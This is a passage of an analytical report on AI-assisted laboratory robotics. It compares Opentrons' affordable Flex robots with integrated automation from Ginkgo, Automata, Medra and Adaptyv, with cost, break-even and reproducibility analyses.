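Here the robot changes a dose because a sample is cloudy, which does not require machine learning. Whoever wrote the protocol chose both the limit of 0.8 and the response before the run began. The reading comes from a light detector rather than a camera, and the robot has to carry the plate to the reader. The program would not respond to an unexpected change, such as clumps forming at the bottom of a well, unless the change pushed the reading over the limit.

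### Training data from the NVIDIA project

A robot that responds to images needs a model that can recognise what they show. Opentrons (2026) announced on 5 February 2026 that it was using two products from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Isaac and Cosmos, to develop training data for such models. Isaac simulates robots and their surroundings, and Cosmos includes models that generate realistic video of physical scenes.

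Simulation is useful because a model may need thousands of examples of a crooked plate or a missing tip, and staging them all in a laboratory would be slow. A simulator can vary the lighting and the position of each object, and it can label every image correctly because it created the scene. However, simulated liquids may not foam, cling or form bubbles as real ones do, so a model trained only on simulations could fail on the samples that matter most.

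Opentrons therefore also wants data from real experiments. It planned to invite scientists at the SLAS laboratory automation conference in Boston that month to join a programme and contribute data from their own runs. The company emphasised the size of its worldwide fleet, but the need to sign up suggests that most of those robots do not already supply such data.

The project's immediate product is data. Opentrons did not name a finished model, give the size of the data set or say when customers could use the results. Atwood described a closed loop in which AI proposes an experiment, robots carry it out and the results shape the next one, but he presented it as a prospect ("We see a future"). The e-book places the loop in its last stage and says Opentrons expects to use a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and written instructions and produces a robot's movements.

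### Passing work between two companies' agents

Many experiments also need equipment that does not fit on the Flex's deck. HighRes, a laboratory automation company based in Massachusetts, makes Cellario, software that schedules several instruments in one workflow. On 4 February 2026, Opentrons (2026) and HighRes announced a partnership to connect Cellario with OpentronsAI. They planned a live demonstration at the same Boston conference.

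The demonstration was to use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and operates other software. A scientist would make a request in ordinary language, and agents on the two companies' systems would exchange messages to plan and carry out the experiment. The companies did not explain how the agents would divide the work. Presumably, OpentronsAI would write the pipetting steps and an agent on HighRes's system would reserve the other instruments.

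Coordination is likely to be the hard part. If a plate is ready but the next instrument is busy, the scheduling agent can make the plate wait. That isn't safe for some plates, because an enzyme may keep working during the wait and change the result. The two agents would have to share information about what is in the plate, or a person would have to set a time limit in advance.

The companies called this the industry's first "agent-to-agent" laboratory workflow. They gave no price or sales date. The announcement is evidence that they planned a demonstration, but not that customers can buy the combined system or that it works reliably outside a prepared setting.

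### The library and voice commands

Two of the plans hi-Tech.ua reported overlap with products Opentrons already has. One is the cloud library for scientists' own protocols. According to Opentrons' *Protocol Development*, the current Protocol Library includes user-submitted protocols as well as verified ones. SelectScience's *Opentrons unveils new protocol library and generative AI tools*, which covers a February 2024 announcement, describes the aim of building the largest open-access set of liquid-handling protocols.

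The other plan is to add large language models so that researchers can give the robot commands by text or voice. The same February 2024 announcement included Opentrons' first tool for generating protocols with language models, so researchers can already type requests. The new part would be speech, or controlling the robot directly without downloading and importing a file. Direct control would be faster, but it could remove the step where someone reads the protocol before the robot starts.

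### Following one request from start to finish

Running an experiment involves at least four abilities: writing the protocol, checking it before the run, noticing faults during the run, and interpreting the result. Reports about AI in laboratories often treat these as a single ability. A researcher might type "dilute these samples and measure absorbance" into OpentronsAI. Absorbance is the plate reader's measure of how much light a sample blocks.

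**Writing the protocol.** The request leaves out most of the details the robot needs. OpentronsAI can prompt the researcher for them, including the number of samples, how far to dilute them and what colour of light to use. Here there are eight samples of a yellow dye, one in each row of a flat-bottomed plate. The researcher wants to halve the concentration five times and measure in blue light, which yellow dye absorbs well. OpentronsAI writes a six-column version of the earlier twofold dilution, with 200 microlitres of dye in column 1 and 100 microlitres of water in each of the other columns.

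**Checking it before the run.** The app can confirm that there are enough tips and that the reader is in a permitted position. But this draft has a mistake that breaks none of the software's rules. Columns 1 to 5 each receive liquid and then pass 100 microlitres on, or start with extra and pass it on, so they all end with 100 microlitres. Column 6 passes nothing on and ends with 200. The reader's light therefore crosses twice the depth of liquid in column 6, and the absorbance doubles. If column 1 reads 1.6, the results look like this:

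| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final volume (µL) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reading if all wells held 100 µL | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Actual reading | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The protocol needs one more step, which removes 100 microlitres from column 6 before the measurement. The preview can show the unequal volumes, but a person has to notice them and know why they matter.

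A preview is also a poor test of steps that depend on measurements. According to Opentrons, every reading is zero during a simulation. If the researcher adds an instruction to re-dilute any well that reads above 1.0, the preview skips the extra dilution. In the real run, column 1 would trigger it, and the robot might then run out of tips. A programmer can avoid this by giving the simulation made-up readings.

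The robot can detect faults during a run, such as a blocked tip or water running out, and pause for error recovery. According to Opentrons' *Protocol Run*, it then offers remedies suited to the fault, such as retrying with new tips, but a person chooses among them and does any refilling by hand.

Other faults can go unnoticed. A bubble in a well can scatter light and change the reading, but the Flex has no sensor for bubbles. A photograph might show one if someone has turned on the camera and looks at the picture. The robot can also fail to detect a missing tip, because it turns off its tip sensor when a protocol picks up only one, two or three tips. It can then carry on without the tip until something else goes wrong.

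**Interpreting the result.** The plate reader returns a number for each well, and the protocol can convert the numbers into concentrations if someone has written the formula. The numbers don't show why columns 5 and 6 have the same reading. Unequal volumes, a bubble in column 6 or an error in the last transfer could explain it. The researcher has to compare the readings with the protocol, look at the plate and perhaps repeat the measurement. Opentrons' e-book lists four tasks for OpentronsAI, all of which involve creating, improving or previewing protocols rather than explaining experimental results.

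The researcher can save the readings as a file and select it as the input for another protocol. If separate software analysed the file and chose the next experiment, the laboratory would have a closed loop. The e-book's example of an autonomous loop is work published in 2023 by Gabe Gomes' team at Carnegie Mellon University, in which AI planned chemical reactions and ran them on an Opentrons robot. A laboratory with the necessary programming skills can therefore build a loop around the company's robots, but Opentrons still lists autonomous experimentation as a future product.

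## Inexpensive stand-alone robots or whole automated laboratories

A closed loop usually involves several instruments besides the liquid handler, such as an incubator or a centrifuge. Opentrons sells affordable stand-alone robots and leaves each laboratory to decide how to connect them with its other equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks, Automata and Medra combine many instruments into one system. Adaptyv runs its own automated laboratory and sells the results.

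### The case for many affordable robots

In its Y Combinator profile, Opentrons describes its mission as giving scientists a common platform for sharing protocols and reproducing each other's results. Published methods often leave out details such as how fast to draw up a thick liquid, and each laboratory fills the gaps in its own way. A shared robot program includes those details, and more laboratories can use the program as more of them own the robot.

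That requires a robot that ordinary research groups can buy. Brennan-Badal, while still chief executive, told theCUBE's *Physical AI & Robotics Leaders* that other makers build large machines with perfectly square frames so that the pipette always arrives in the right place. Opentrons, he said, builds smaller ones and uses sensors and software to check and correct the pipette's position. He also said that scientists can pay for the robots from their discretionary budgets and have them running within an hour or two. Laboratories can add robots when they need more capacity. During the pandemic, Opentrons put 40 of them into about 140 square metres to process Covid-19 tests.

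Open software also lets customers develop uses outside the company's expertise. Opentrons specialises in biology, but the Carnegie Mellon group used its robot for chemistry and, according to Brennan-Badal, released the work as open source.

Anyone can read a program for the Flex, but another maker's robot cannot run it without a translation. Brennan-Badal described customers' applications as "unique to our platform" and agreed with the interviewer that this makes switching to a competitor costly. The problem is common across the industry. Promega's *Selecting Lab Automation Instruments* warns buyers that changing to another vendor's liquid handler later is "not trivial".

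### How much cheaper the Flex is

Opentrons' *Workstations* lists seven packages for the Flex, with starting prices from $45,000 to $96,250. The package for purifying proteins with magnetic beads starts at $48,000, compared with just under $40,000 at the robot's launch. The basic sequencing package has gone from just under $50,000 to $59,500. Both prices have risen by about a fifth, although the contents of the packages may have changed.

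For comparison, a typical liquid handler from Hamilton, an established maker, costs $40,000 to $100,000, according to Abhishaike Mahajan's essay *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* (2026). The equipment dealer Boston Industries lists a Beckman Coulter machine with an 8-channel and a 96-channel arm at $94,995. Dealers often sell second-hand equipment, so a new machine could cost considerably more.

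| Liquid handler | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flex for copying DNA | From $45,000 | Opentrons |
| Flex for sequencing preparation | From $59,500 | Opentrons |
| Flex for sequencing preparation, 96 samples at a time | From $96,250 | Opentrons |
| Hamilton | $40,000–$100,000 | Mahajan |
| Beckman Coulter, two pipetting arms | $94,995 | Boston Industries |

The cheapest Flex package costs about half as much as the Beckman Coulter machine, and the most expensive costs slightly more than it. Opentrons' packages include modules such as the magnetic block, so they may be better value for a laboratory that needs those modules. But Brennan-Badal's claim that the company's robots can automate drug screening at one-thirtieth of the nearest competitor's cost is hard to reconcile with the list prices.

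Brennan-Badal also contrasted robots that start under $20,000 with automated laboratories that cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to many millions. A robot at that price is a basic liquid handler, while an automated laboratory includes many instruments and the machinery to connect them. Opentrons' low-cost reputation fits the OT-2 better than a fully equipped Flex. *Unlocking the efficiency of genomics laboratories with robotic liquid-handling*, a 2020 article in *BMC Genomics*, divides liquid handlers into four tiers, with Hamilton's and Tecan's machines in the first and the OT-2 in the third, among the low-cost options.

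Cheap hardware can also waste a laboratory's time. Mahajan mentions tips that do not attach properly, positions that drift and calibration that goes wrong. One startup, Zeon Systems, is betting that a robot with good enough vision can detect and correct such faults, so the hardware can be less precise. If that works, it would strengthen Opentrons' strategy. It also gives the company a practical reason to add camera vision, which it still lists as "Coming". Expensive machines take effort to learn too, and Hamilton charges $3,500 to $5,000 for its training seminars.

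### Why the number of robots might matter for AI

Brennan-Badal argued that cheaper experiments produce more data, and that more data produces better AI models. Atwood told Demaitre (2026), in *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows*, that AI systems also need images, sensor readings and records of what the robot did in real experiments, because experienced scientists notice how a liquid behaves in a well, or that a reaction looks slightly wrong, but seldom write this down. A company with robots in thousands of laboratories could in principle collect far more of this data than one with a single site.

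Many sites also provide something that a single laboratory cannot, however many experiments it runs. Every laboratory has small biases of its own, from its water, its cells or the temperature of the room. Repeating a measurement there leaves the bias in place. If the biases of different laboratories are independent, the typical error of the overall average is:

typical error = √(bias² ÷ number of laboratories + random variation² ÷ number of measurements)

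Suppose each laboratory's measurements typically have a bias of 10 percent and a random variation of 5 percent. The average of 1,000 measurements from one laboratory would still have an error of about 10 percent, while the average of ten measurements from each of 100 laboratories would have an error of about 1 percent. An AI model trained only on data from the one laboratory may learn that laboratory's biases along with the biology.

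A command such as "mix five times" means nearly the same thing on identical robots, so records from different laboratories are easier to combine. But identical robots can also share errors. If every Flex delivers slightly too little of a thick liquid, the error is the same in all hundred laboratories, and combining the records does not average it out.

The bigger difficulty is getting complete data. A Flex can record its own steps and the readings from its plate reader, but the result that matters often comes from a sequencer or mass spectrometer that is part of someone else's system. Without that result, a model could learn how to pipette properly but not whether the experiment worked. Opentrons would also have to know what was in each well, and many drug companies would not want to reveal that.

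### Laboratories that move their own samples

Supporters of integrated laboratories argue that stand-alone robots are limited by their reliance on people to carry plates between instruments. Mahajan describes a liquid handler as an island because, however fast it pipettes, the experiment can go no faster than the graduate student who takes the plate to the incubator. If a plate needs to be moved at two in the morning, the work has to wait unless someone stays late.

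Engineers have long dealt with this by building a workcell, which is a robotic arm placed among several instruments, with software to schedule them. According to Ginkgo, a conventional workcell is hard to change because a new instrument can require a complete redesign.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells and sells laboratory services, builds its system from units called Reconfigurable Automation Carts. Ginkgo Automation's *End-to-end Lab Automation Solutions* describes a cart as an enclosure, usually 75 centimetres wide, with one or two instruments, a small robotic arm, a computer and a section of track. Staff line up the carts so that the track sections join. A plate travels along the track to the correct cart, where the arm moves it into the instrument. Users can rearrange the carts for another project, according to AIChE's *Automating the Future of Genetic Engineering*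 (2025). If the plate reader is always busy, they can add a cart with another plate reader.

An NPR reporter visited Ginkgo's own laboratory for Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). The robot arms stand in glass cases, and the track looks like an oversized toy train set. A large screen shows the day's experiments and each robot's tasks.

That schedule comes from Ginkgo's software, Catalyst, which can run several people's experiments at once. Suppose a plate needs 10 minutes of pipetting, an hour in an incubator and 10 minutes in a reader. Six plates processed one at a time take eight hours. If the incubator can hold all six, the software can start a new plate every 10 minutes and finish the last after 130 minutes. A person could do the same, but would have to move a plate every few minutes.

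A longer chain of instruments has more places to fail. If each transfer between instruments works 99 times out of 100, a workflow with 20 transfers finishes without a fault only 82 percent of the time. Ginkgo therefore sells remote support, and says its engineers can fix 80 to 90 percent of errors from a distance. The rest need someone in the laboratory. The engineers monitor customers' systems 15 hours a day, five days a week, so an error outside those hours may have to wait.

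R&D World reports that Ginkgo began selling the carts in mid-2024, after using them internally for nearly a decade. Zymergen, which Ginkgo later bought, developed them. Customers can also use Ginkgo's own carts without buying any. In March, Ginkgo launched a service that lets researchers send experiments to more than 70 instruments from a web browser (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026).

Automata, based in London, sells a similar system, LINQ, which is the size and shape of ordinary laboratory benches. A customer can install it in an existing room without major building work. Mahajan describes a robotic arm and a transport layer, for which Automata has been developing magnetic levitation so that plates can float across the bench in any direction. LINQ's software builds and schedules workflows, handles errors and manages the data. Automata (2026) calls it the "operating layer between AI models and the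 physical lab". An AI system would send its experiment to the software, which would pass the right commands to each instrument.

### Medra's robots for instruments made for people

Medra, a San Francisco company, argues that conventional automation leaves out most of the equipment scientists use. According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, only about 5 percent of the instruments on a typical bench can connect to it. The rest have lids, buttons and handles for human hands. Ginkgo says its carts work with most laboratory instruments, but it makes a mounting kit and writes software for each new type. Medra wants its robots to use the instruments more or less as they are.

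Its arms come from a manufacturer that also supplies Toyota's factories. Each has a camera near the gripper, and the system has nine kinds of sensor. When an arm opens a centrifuge, which spins tubes at high speed, the camera reads the rotor's angle so that the arm can balance the load. The system also records the angle and depth of each pipette tip and the time between additions. Experienced scientists often know these details only by habit, and the laboratory loses that knowledge when they leave.

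Medra's software can also read the results and rewrite the protocol, either on its own or after a person approves. Michelle Lee, the founder and chief executive, told Core Memory about a customer whose antibodies appeared not to bind to their target. The software narrowed the problem to two possible explanations, designed a test to distinguish them, and proposed an extra mixing step. Binding then rose from zero to more than 70 percent. This is a single success reported by the seller, and an experienced scientist might also have thought of mixing the samples.

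Lee first tried something closer to what Opentrons sells. From 2022 to 2024, Medra developed standard boxes for growing cells, but every laboratory wanted the work done differently and Lee ended the trials. The Flex is less exposed to this problem because users can reprogram it and change its modules. Still, more than 85 percent of Medra's customers ask for something the company has not done before, which suggests that a fixed set of modules will often lack something a laboratory needs.

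When Core Memory visited, Medra had about a hundred robot arms, and five customers had experiments scheduled. The arms were running antibody-binding tests, which is better evidence that Medra can repeat one kind of work than that it can do many kinds at scale. The robots couldn't tell colourless liquids apart, and people still unpacked and loaded the supplies.

### Buying the experiment instead of the robot

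Customers of Adaptyv, a company in Lausanne, Switzerland, can have proteins tested without a laboratory of their own. They send their designs as text, since a protein's sequence can be written as a string of letters, one for each building block. Adaptyv tests the proteins in its automated laboratory and returns the measurements. According to Pulse 2.0's *Adaptyv Raises $40 Million Series A As Automated Biology Lab Throughput Grows*, AI agents can submit designs too, and Adaptyv has demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude. The company has more than 100 customers, including the drug makers Roche and Novo Nordisk, and says its throughput has grown more than fivefold in a year.

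Earlier attempts to rent out automated laboratories struggled. Mahajan describes Transcriptic, founded in 2012, which let customers specify experiments through a website. One former user recalled having to buy an enzyme, ship it to the company, pay to have it moved into suitable tubes and then set up the procedure. By that point it might have been easier to do the experiment by hand. Transcriptic became part of Strateos, which shut down in 2023.

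Mahajan contrasts this with Plasmidsaurus, which built its business mostly on one service, sequencing plasmids that customers mail in. A university laboratory manager made a similar distinction in a comment under the essay. The laboratory sends out all its sequencing and sometimes its cloning, but makes its own lentivirus, a virus that carries genes into cells, because the work needs specialist adjustment. Adaptyv's testing of protein designs is closer to the Plasmidsaurus model, since customers have no materials to ship and many want similar measurements.

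### What each approach costs in money and time

| | Flex | Ginkgo's carts | Medra | Adaptyv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer buys | A robot | A connected system, or time on Ginkgo's | Work by Medra's robots | Test results |
| Range of experiments | Pipetting and what the modules add | Whatever the adapted instruments can do | Also instruments made for hands | The tests on offer |
| Work left for people | Loading, carrying plates, some repairs | Loading, some repairs | Loading, approving changes if they wish | Sending designs |
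| Changing the work | New protocol or module | New protocol or cart | Software plans a new set-up | Another test, if offered |

None of the three integrated suppliers advertises a price comparable to the Flex's list price. Mahajan calls the Ginkgo and Automata systems "extremely expensive" and says they suit organisations that already run thousands of experiments a week. Medra's first customer signed a contract worth at least $100,000.

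The best available evidence on hands-on time comes from Ginkgo, which claims that its carts reduced it by 88 percent in a drug discovery workflow previously done by hand, but by only 30 to 40 percent compared with a partly automated method of preparing DNA for sequencing. A laboratory that already owns a Flex should expect a reduction closer to the lower figure. The two workflows were different and Ginkgo chose both examples, but it makes sense that the first robot would save more time than the system that connects it to other robots.

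In the sequencing example, a six-hour procedure needed two scientists instead of three, which saved six hours of labor. At $100 an hour, the rate Mahajan assumes for an automation engineer, each run saves $600. If the connected system cost $1 million more than stand-alone robots, a laboratory would need about 1,670 runs to recover the difference. That would take nearly seven years at one run per working day, or 16 months at five runs a day. The calculation leaves out maintenance and the value of running overnight, which could be the main reason to buy the connected system.

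The Flex is quicker to install. Opentrons advertises the basic sequencing package as ready to ship in ten business days. Ginkgo says that, at best, a new system takes three to four months and an extension takes one month. Adapting an unfamiliar instrument adds several months. After installation, the Flex's time advantage may shrink or reverse. A Flex user who needs a new type of measurement has to carry the plates elsewhere or connect another instrument, while a user of the carts may already have the necessary instrument on the track.

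Which approach produces better data depends on what the researcher wants to know. A central laboratory suits a company that has to choose the best of 500 proteins, because any bias in the laboratory affects all 500 in roughly the same way and so changes their ranking little. Its software can also record where each plate went and how long it waited, information that in an ordinary laboratory may exist only in separate logs or someone's memory. Robots in many laboratories are better for finding out whether a result holds elsewhere. The companies' own figures do not show which approach produces better data overall, because none of them comes from running the same experiment both ways.

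### What the recent deals show about demand

Investors have put similar amounts into both strategies within a year:

| Company | Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medra | December 2025 | $52 million | Human Capital |
| Automata | January 2026 | $45 million | Dimension |
| Adaptyv | August 2026 | $40 million | Highland Europe |
| Opentrons | October 2026 | $40 million | Avego |

Opentrons is the oldest of the four and has by far the most machines in use, yet it raised no more than Adaptyv did in its Series A. The amounts are weak evidence of which strategy investors prefer, and they do not show that any of the systems works well. The rounds do show that investors expect laboratories to spend more on automation but have not settled on one way of selling it.

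Purchases are more direct evidence of demand. In September 2026 Ginkgo announced that Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, was buying one of its automated laboratories for a new research site in Waltham, Massachusetts. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo had previously used Ginkgo as an outside research partner. Ginkgo presented the deal as part of a move away from manual benches and "walk-up automation", meaning individual machines such as the Flex. It did not publish a price or any results from the site.

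Novo's decision also complicates Mahajan's prediction that automated laboratories will eventually become shared services. Mahajan reasons that a shared facility can keep its robots busy, make its own chemicals cheaply and attract more customers with lower prices. Novo instead moved from buying research as a service to owning the equipment. Unlike most university groups, it may have enough work to keep its own robots busy.

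Other customers show demand similar to Novo's. Automata says its customers include five top pharmaceutical companies and that repeat orders are driving its growth. Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) reports an agreement between Medra and the drug company Genentech. Demand also extends to universities. According to SynBioBeta, Ginkgo plans to install carts at Caltech, the University of Maryland, Northwestern University and the MIT Media Lab, with public funding. Opentrons has sold many of its robots to institutions like these, but the subsidies make it hard to tell what they would have bought with their own money.

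### Who connects the instruments, and who keeps the data

The two strategies differ more in who connects the equipment than in the robots themselves. A laboratory that buys a Flex has to connect it to other equipment itself or pay someone to do so. This keeps the initial price low and lets the laboratory choose its own instruments, but it needs someone who can write the software and fix it when an instrument changes. Ginkgo Bioworks, Automata and Medra do this work for their customers. Ginkgo quotes one customer, the biotechnology executive Sri Kosuri, who runs hundreds of thousands of samples a month without an in-house automation team.

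The company that connects the instruments is also better placed to learn from them. Ginkgo's support staff can see a customer's protocols and the raw data from its instruments. Ginkgo says this information reveals little without the customer's own database of what each sample contains, and that customers can disguise it further. Medra lets customers keep their sequences, drug targets and results, but retains what it calls process knowledge, such as the pipette angle or mixing time that worked best. It can then use what it learned from one customer's experiment to help another customer, who may be a competitor of the first.

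Opentrons has far more robots than Medra, but it depends on their owners to contribute data. Medra has about a hundred robot arms and records what all of them do. Medra's fleet could therefore be more useful for training AI, unless many Opentrons customers agree to share their data. Opentrons could offer them better models or cheaper supplies in return, but it has not announced any such offer.

A laboratory can combine the two approaches. At the Acceleration Consortium, a research group in Toronto, three robotic arms with cameras work with an Opentrons OT-2 to automate whole experiments, according to the University of Toronto's *SDL0 AI and Automation*. The partnership with HighRes would similarly make the Flex part of a larger system. Established makers are also combining the approaches. Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter Life Sciences, invested in Automata's January round, and the two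 companies plan to combine Danaher's instruments with Automata's software.

Such combinations could help Opentrons sell more robots but weaken its claim to be the place where AI learns from experiments. A Flex inside another company's system would record its own pipetting, but the software running the whole system would also record what happened to the plate before and after, and whether the experiment worked.

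## The argument that robots are not what slows research

Opentrons, Ginkgo and Medra expect laboratories to make discoveries faster once they can run more experiments with less manual work. Many people who work with laboratory robots are less sure. Their objections include the cost of programming a robot and the time it takes to grow cells and test drugs.

### Experiments that change too often to program

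For *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, Mahajan spoke to 16 people, including the heads of Ginkgo, Medra and several smaller automation companies. The conversations suggested that laboratories could automate nearly everything they do if they had enough engineers. They mostly don't automate their work because they run each protocol too few times to make automation worthwhile.

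In Mahajan's example, an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 40 hours getting a new protocol to work, which comes to $4,000. Over 10,000 runs, that is 40 cents a run. Over 50 runs, it is $80 a run, and a person might as well do the work by hand. If the researcher changes the experiment after five runs, it is $800 a run.

Such changes are normal in research. Ian Holland, an automation engineer, and Jamie Davies, who runs a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, point out in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (2020) that a group may use a protocol for one short project and then drop it. The people who know the protocol best are often students or researchers on short contracts, who may leave before the automation becomes worthwhile. Hospital laboratories automate more because they repeat the same tests for years.

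Even Ginkgo accepts much of this argument. Its co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that conventional integrated automation is like a subway, which moves many people along a fixed route, while the laboratory bench is like a car. Most science happens at the bench because researchers want to change their experiments from day to day. Ginkgo presents its movable carts as a way to get both capacity and flexibility.

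Holland and Davies cite a text-mining study which found that 89 percent of life science articles described at least one manual procedure with an automated alternative. This doesn't refute the sceptics, whose argument is about which procedures are worth automating, not which ones can be automated.

AI could change that by reducing programming time. Mahajan describes three startups that work on this. Synthace's programming language lets the same protocol run on different makers' robots. Briefly Bio uses language models to turn a scientist's written procedure into a structured one and checks that a robot could physically carry it out. Tetsuwan Scientific works out the volumes and plate layouts from a description of the samples and controls. OpentronsAI serves a similar purpose, but only for Opentrons' robots. If such tools cut the 40 hours to four, the cost of a protocol would fall to $80 a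 run after five runs instead of 50.

However, writing the program is only part of the 40 hours. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (Tian and Sterman, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who build, operate or use biofoundries. Several said that researchers first have to get an experiment working by hand. One explained that a plate may not fit tightly on a robot's metal heater, so bacteria that should be at 42 °C may be cooler than the log shows. Someone who has done the step in a water bath knows to check for this. Another warned that cells can stop growing after a lab switches pipette tip brands, because the plastic contains different additives. An AI tool could write a correct program and still miss both problems until someone tested it with real samples.

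### The work that robots create

Robots also need attention after someone has programmed them. The University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* summarises a study of synthetic biology laboratories by Barbara Ribeiro and three colleagues. They found that automation did not remove routine work, as researchers spent time preparing, repairing and supervising robots, and checking and standardising the larger amounts of data that automation produced. The summary gives no hours for this work, so it is hard to tell how much of the saved time it used up.

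Failures can waste time and samples because people notice them late. A participant in Tian and Sterman's interviews could tell from the smell on opening an incubator whether a yeast culture was healthy ("beer") or spoiled ("garbage"). With a biofoundry, the same researcher might see only a bad result at the end and not know which step went wrong. Another participant said that a failed culture wastes two weeks. A robot can also repeat one mistake across thousands of samples before anyone notices.

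The machines record things that a person would miss. The head of a commercial biofoundry told Tian and Sterman that a sudden drop in a pipette's pressure record can reveal which channel failed. Customers have access to these records but rarely use them, and usually complain to their account manager instead. This saves the customer time, but the company's staff still have to find the fault and repeat the run.

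### When a robot pays for itself

A laboratory can combine most of these costs in one calculation:

hours saved per run = hours by hand − set-up hours − (failure rate × hours lost per failure)

Suppose an experiment takes 3 hours by hand. On the robot it takes 1 hour to set up, and one run in ten fails, which adds 5 hours of work. Each run saves an average of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $90, or $70 after subtracting $20 for extra tips and other supplies. A robot that costs $14,000 a year breaks even at 200 runs a year, or about four a week.

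All of these figures are assumptions. The annual cost is roughly that of a $59,500 Flex package spread over five years, plus $2,100 a year for maintenance. The result changes a lot with the other figures:

| Change | Hours saved per run | Money saved per run | Runs a year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | $70 | 200 |
| AI cuts set-up to half an hour | 2.0 | $100 | 140 |
| Failure rate rises to 20% | 1.0 | $40 | 350 |
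| AI cuts set-up to half an hour, but failure rate rises to 20% | 1.5 | $70 | 200 |
| Failure rate rises to 30% | 0.5 | $10 | 1,400 |
| Each failure costs 20 hours | 0 | −$20 | Never |

An AI tool that saves half an hour of set-up has no net benefit here if it causes one more run in ten to fail. If one run in three fails, the robot saves no money, however often the laboratory uses it.

The formula understates the robot's savings because it leaves out the cost of human mistakes. If 5 percent of manual runs also fail, at the same cost, the robot saves $85 a run and breaks even at 165 runs.

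It also leaves out the initial programming, which matters most to laboratories that often change their experiments. Ten new protocols a year, at Mahajan's $4,000 each, would raise the break-even point from 200 runs to 772. If AI reduced the programming to four hours per protocol, the break-even point would fall to 258 runs. For such a laboratory, cheaper programming makes much more difference than a faster set-up.

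Some laboratories have measured larger savings than those assumed here. *Improved efficiency of two-step amplicon PCR using an acoustic liquid handler* estimates that preparing a 96-well plate of DNA samples for sequencing takes 6.5 hours of work with a machine that moves droplets with sound, compared with 12.4 by hand. Supplies cost about $1,500 per plate instead of $2,200. With labor at $60 an hour, the machine saves about $1,055 per plate. Even if it cost $140,000 a year, it would break even at 133 plates a year, before counting failures and programming.

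Batch size also matters. *Clinical Implementation of a High-Throughput Automated Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Test* describes a laboratory that used a Beckman Coulter robot to prepare tumour samples for genetic testing. With 48 DNA and 48 RNA samples, the robot reduced hands-on time from 23 hours to 6. With 16 of each, it reduced hands-on time only from 8 hours to 5. For this smaller batch, the robot freed three hours for other work but delayed the results, because the whole process took an hour longer than by hand.

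### What idle robots show

Mahajan has admired large liquid handlers at well-funded biology startups and been told that nobody really uses them. In Waters' *Coming to Grips with the Reality of Automation in Analytical Laboratories*, a product manager at the instrument maker says that many valuable systems in the laboratories they visit are under-used or completely idle. Holland and Davies also mention the dusty machine in the corner and give reasons for it, such as parts that are no longer sold. Heat-resistant enzymes for copying DNA made a whole generation of machines obsolete because the new protocol had fewer repetitive steps.

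These are anecdotes, and good figures are scarce. The instrument maker Agilent reports that laboratory instruments run on average only 35 percent of the time. The figure covers all kinds of instrument, and Agilent sells services that monitor instrument use. It is also unclear what the 35 percent is a share of. It would mean 14 hours a week if the base is a 40-hour working week, but 59 if it is all 168 hours. Agilent adds that only 4 percent of laboratories use data tools to track this, so most probably don't know their own figure.

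A robot can also be idle most of the time and still be worth buying. If each of the 200 runs in the example took three hours, the robot would work for 600 hours a year, or 7 percent of the time, and would break even. The number of successful runs would be a better sign of waste, but none of these sources gives it.

### Whether robots make results more repeatable

Supporters reply that robots are valuable for their consistency as well as the hours they save. Repeatability is a serious problem in biology. *Engineering biology and automation* (Bultelle, Casas and Kitney, 2024) cites a survey of 1,576 scientists in which 78 percent of the biologists had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's results.

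The evidence that robots help is mixed. *High-Throughput Bacteriophage Testing with Potency Determination* reports one favourable test, on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers measured the concentration of the same phage by hand and with a robot in four independent experiments, each in triplicate. In the most concentrated tube, the coefficient of variation was 33.9 percent by hand and 20.9 percent with the robot. The robot's measurements also varied less in the other three tubes, and the two methods gave similar averages.

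*Towards standardized automated immunomonitoring* reports the opposite result for immune cells. Researchers counted how many cells from three donors responded to a stimulus. The average variation was 11.7 percent when a person added the cells to the plate and 15.9 percent when a robot did. Three donors are too few to establish that the robot was worse, but the result does not support the idea that it was better.

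Two studies used Opentrons' older robot, the OT-2. In *Screening putative polyester polyurethane degrading enzymes with semi-automated cell-free expression*, researchers weighed 1-microlitre drops of water, which should each weigh about 1 milligram. With a new tip for every drop, the robot's volumes varied significantly less than a person's, but its drops averaged 0.92 milligrams, about 8 percent too light. When it reused the same tip, water left inside made the drops less accurate and more variable.

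*High-Throughput DNA Extraction Using Robotic Automation (RoboCTAB) for Large-Scale Genotyping* compares DNA extracted from 32 soybean seedlings, half by hand and half with an OT-2. The robot obtained an average of 1.87 micrograms per sample, compared with 1.06 by hand. Yields varied about as much with one method as with the other, relative to their averages. The number of DNA sequences the laboratory could read from each sample did not differ significantly, so the extra DNA made no clear difference to the data.

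How a laboratory programs its robot may matter as much as the robot itself. Bultelle and colleagues tested ways of diluting lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, in a solvent. Serial dilution from well to well introduced new, linked errors, while the errors were more predictable when each dilution was prepared directly from the original liquid.

Repeatability within one laboratory also does not guarantee that another laboratory will get the same result. Holland and Davies warn that robots running the same protocol can still differ because of their calibration, set-up or materials, and that these differences can be harder to see than a person's mistakes. Much of the problem also lies outside the protocol, and better pipetting cannot fix an experiment that lacks the right controls. Lab Manager attributes 10.8 percent of the cost of irreproducible research to laboratory protocols, compared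 with 27.6 percent to study design and 25.5 percent to data analysis and reporting.

### Waiting for cells and preparing experiments

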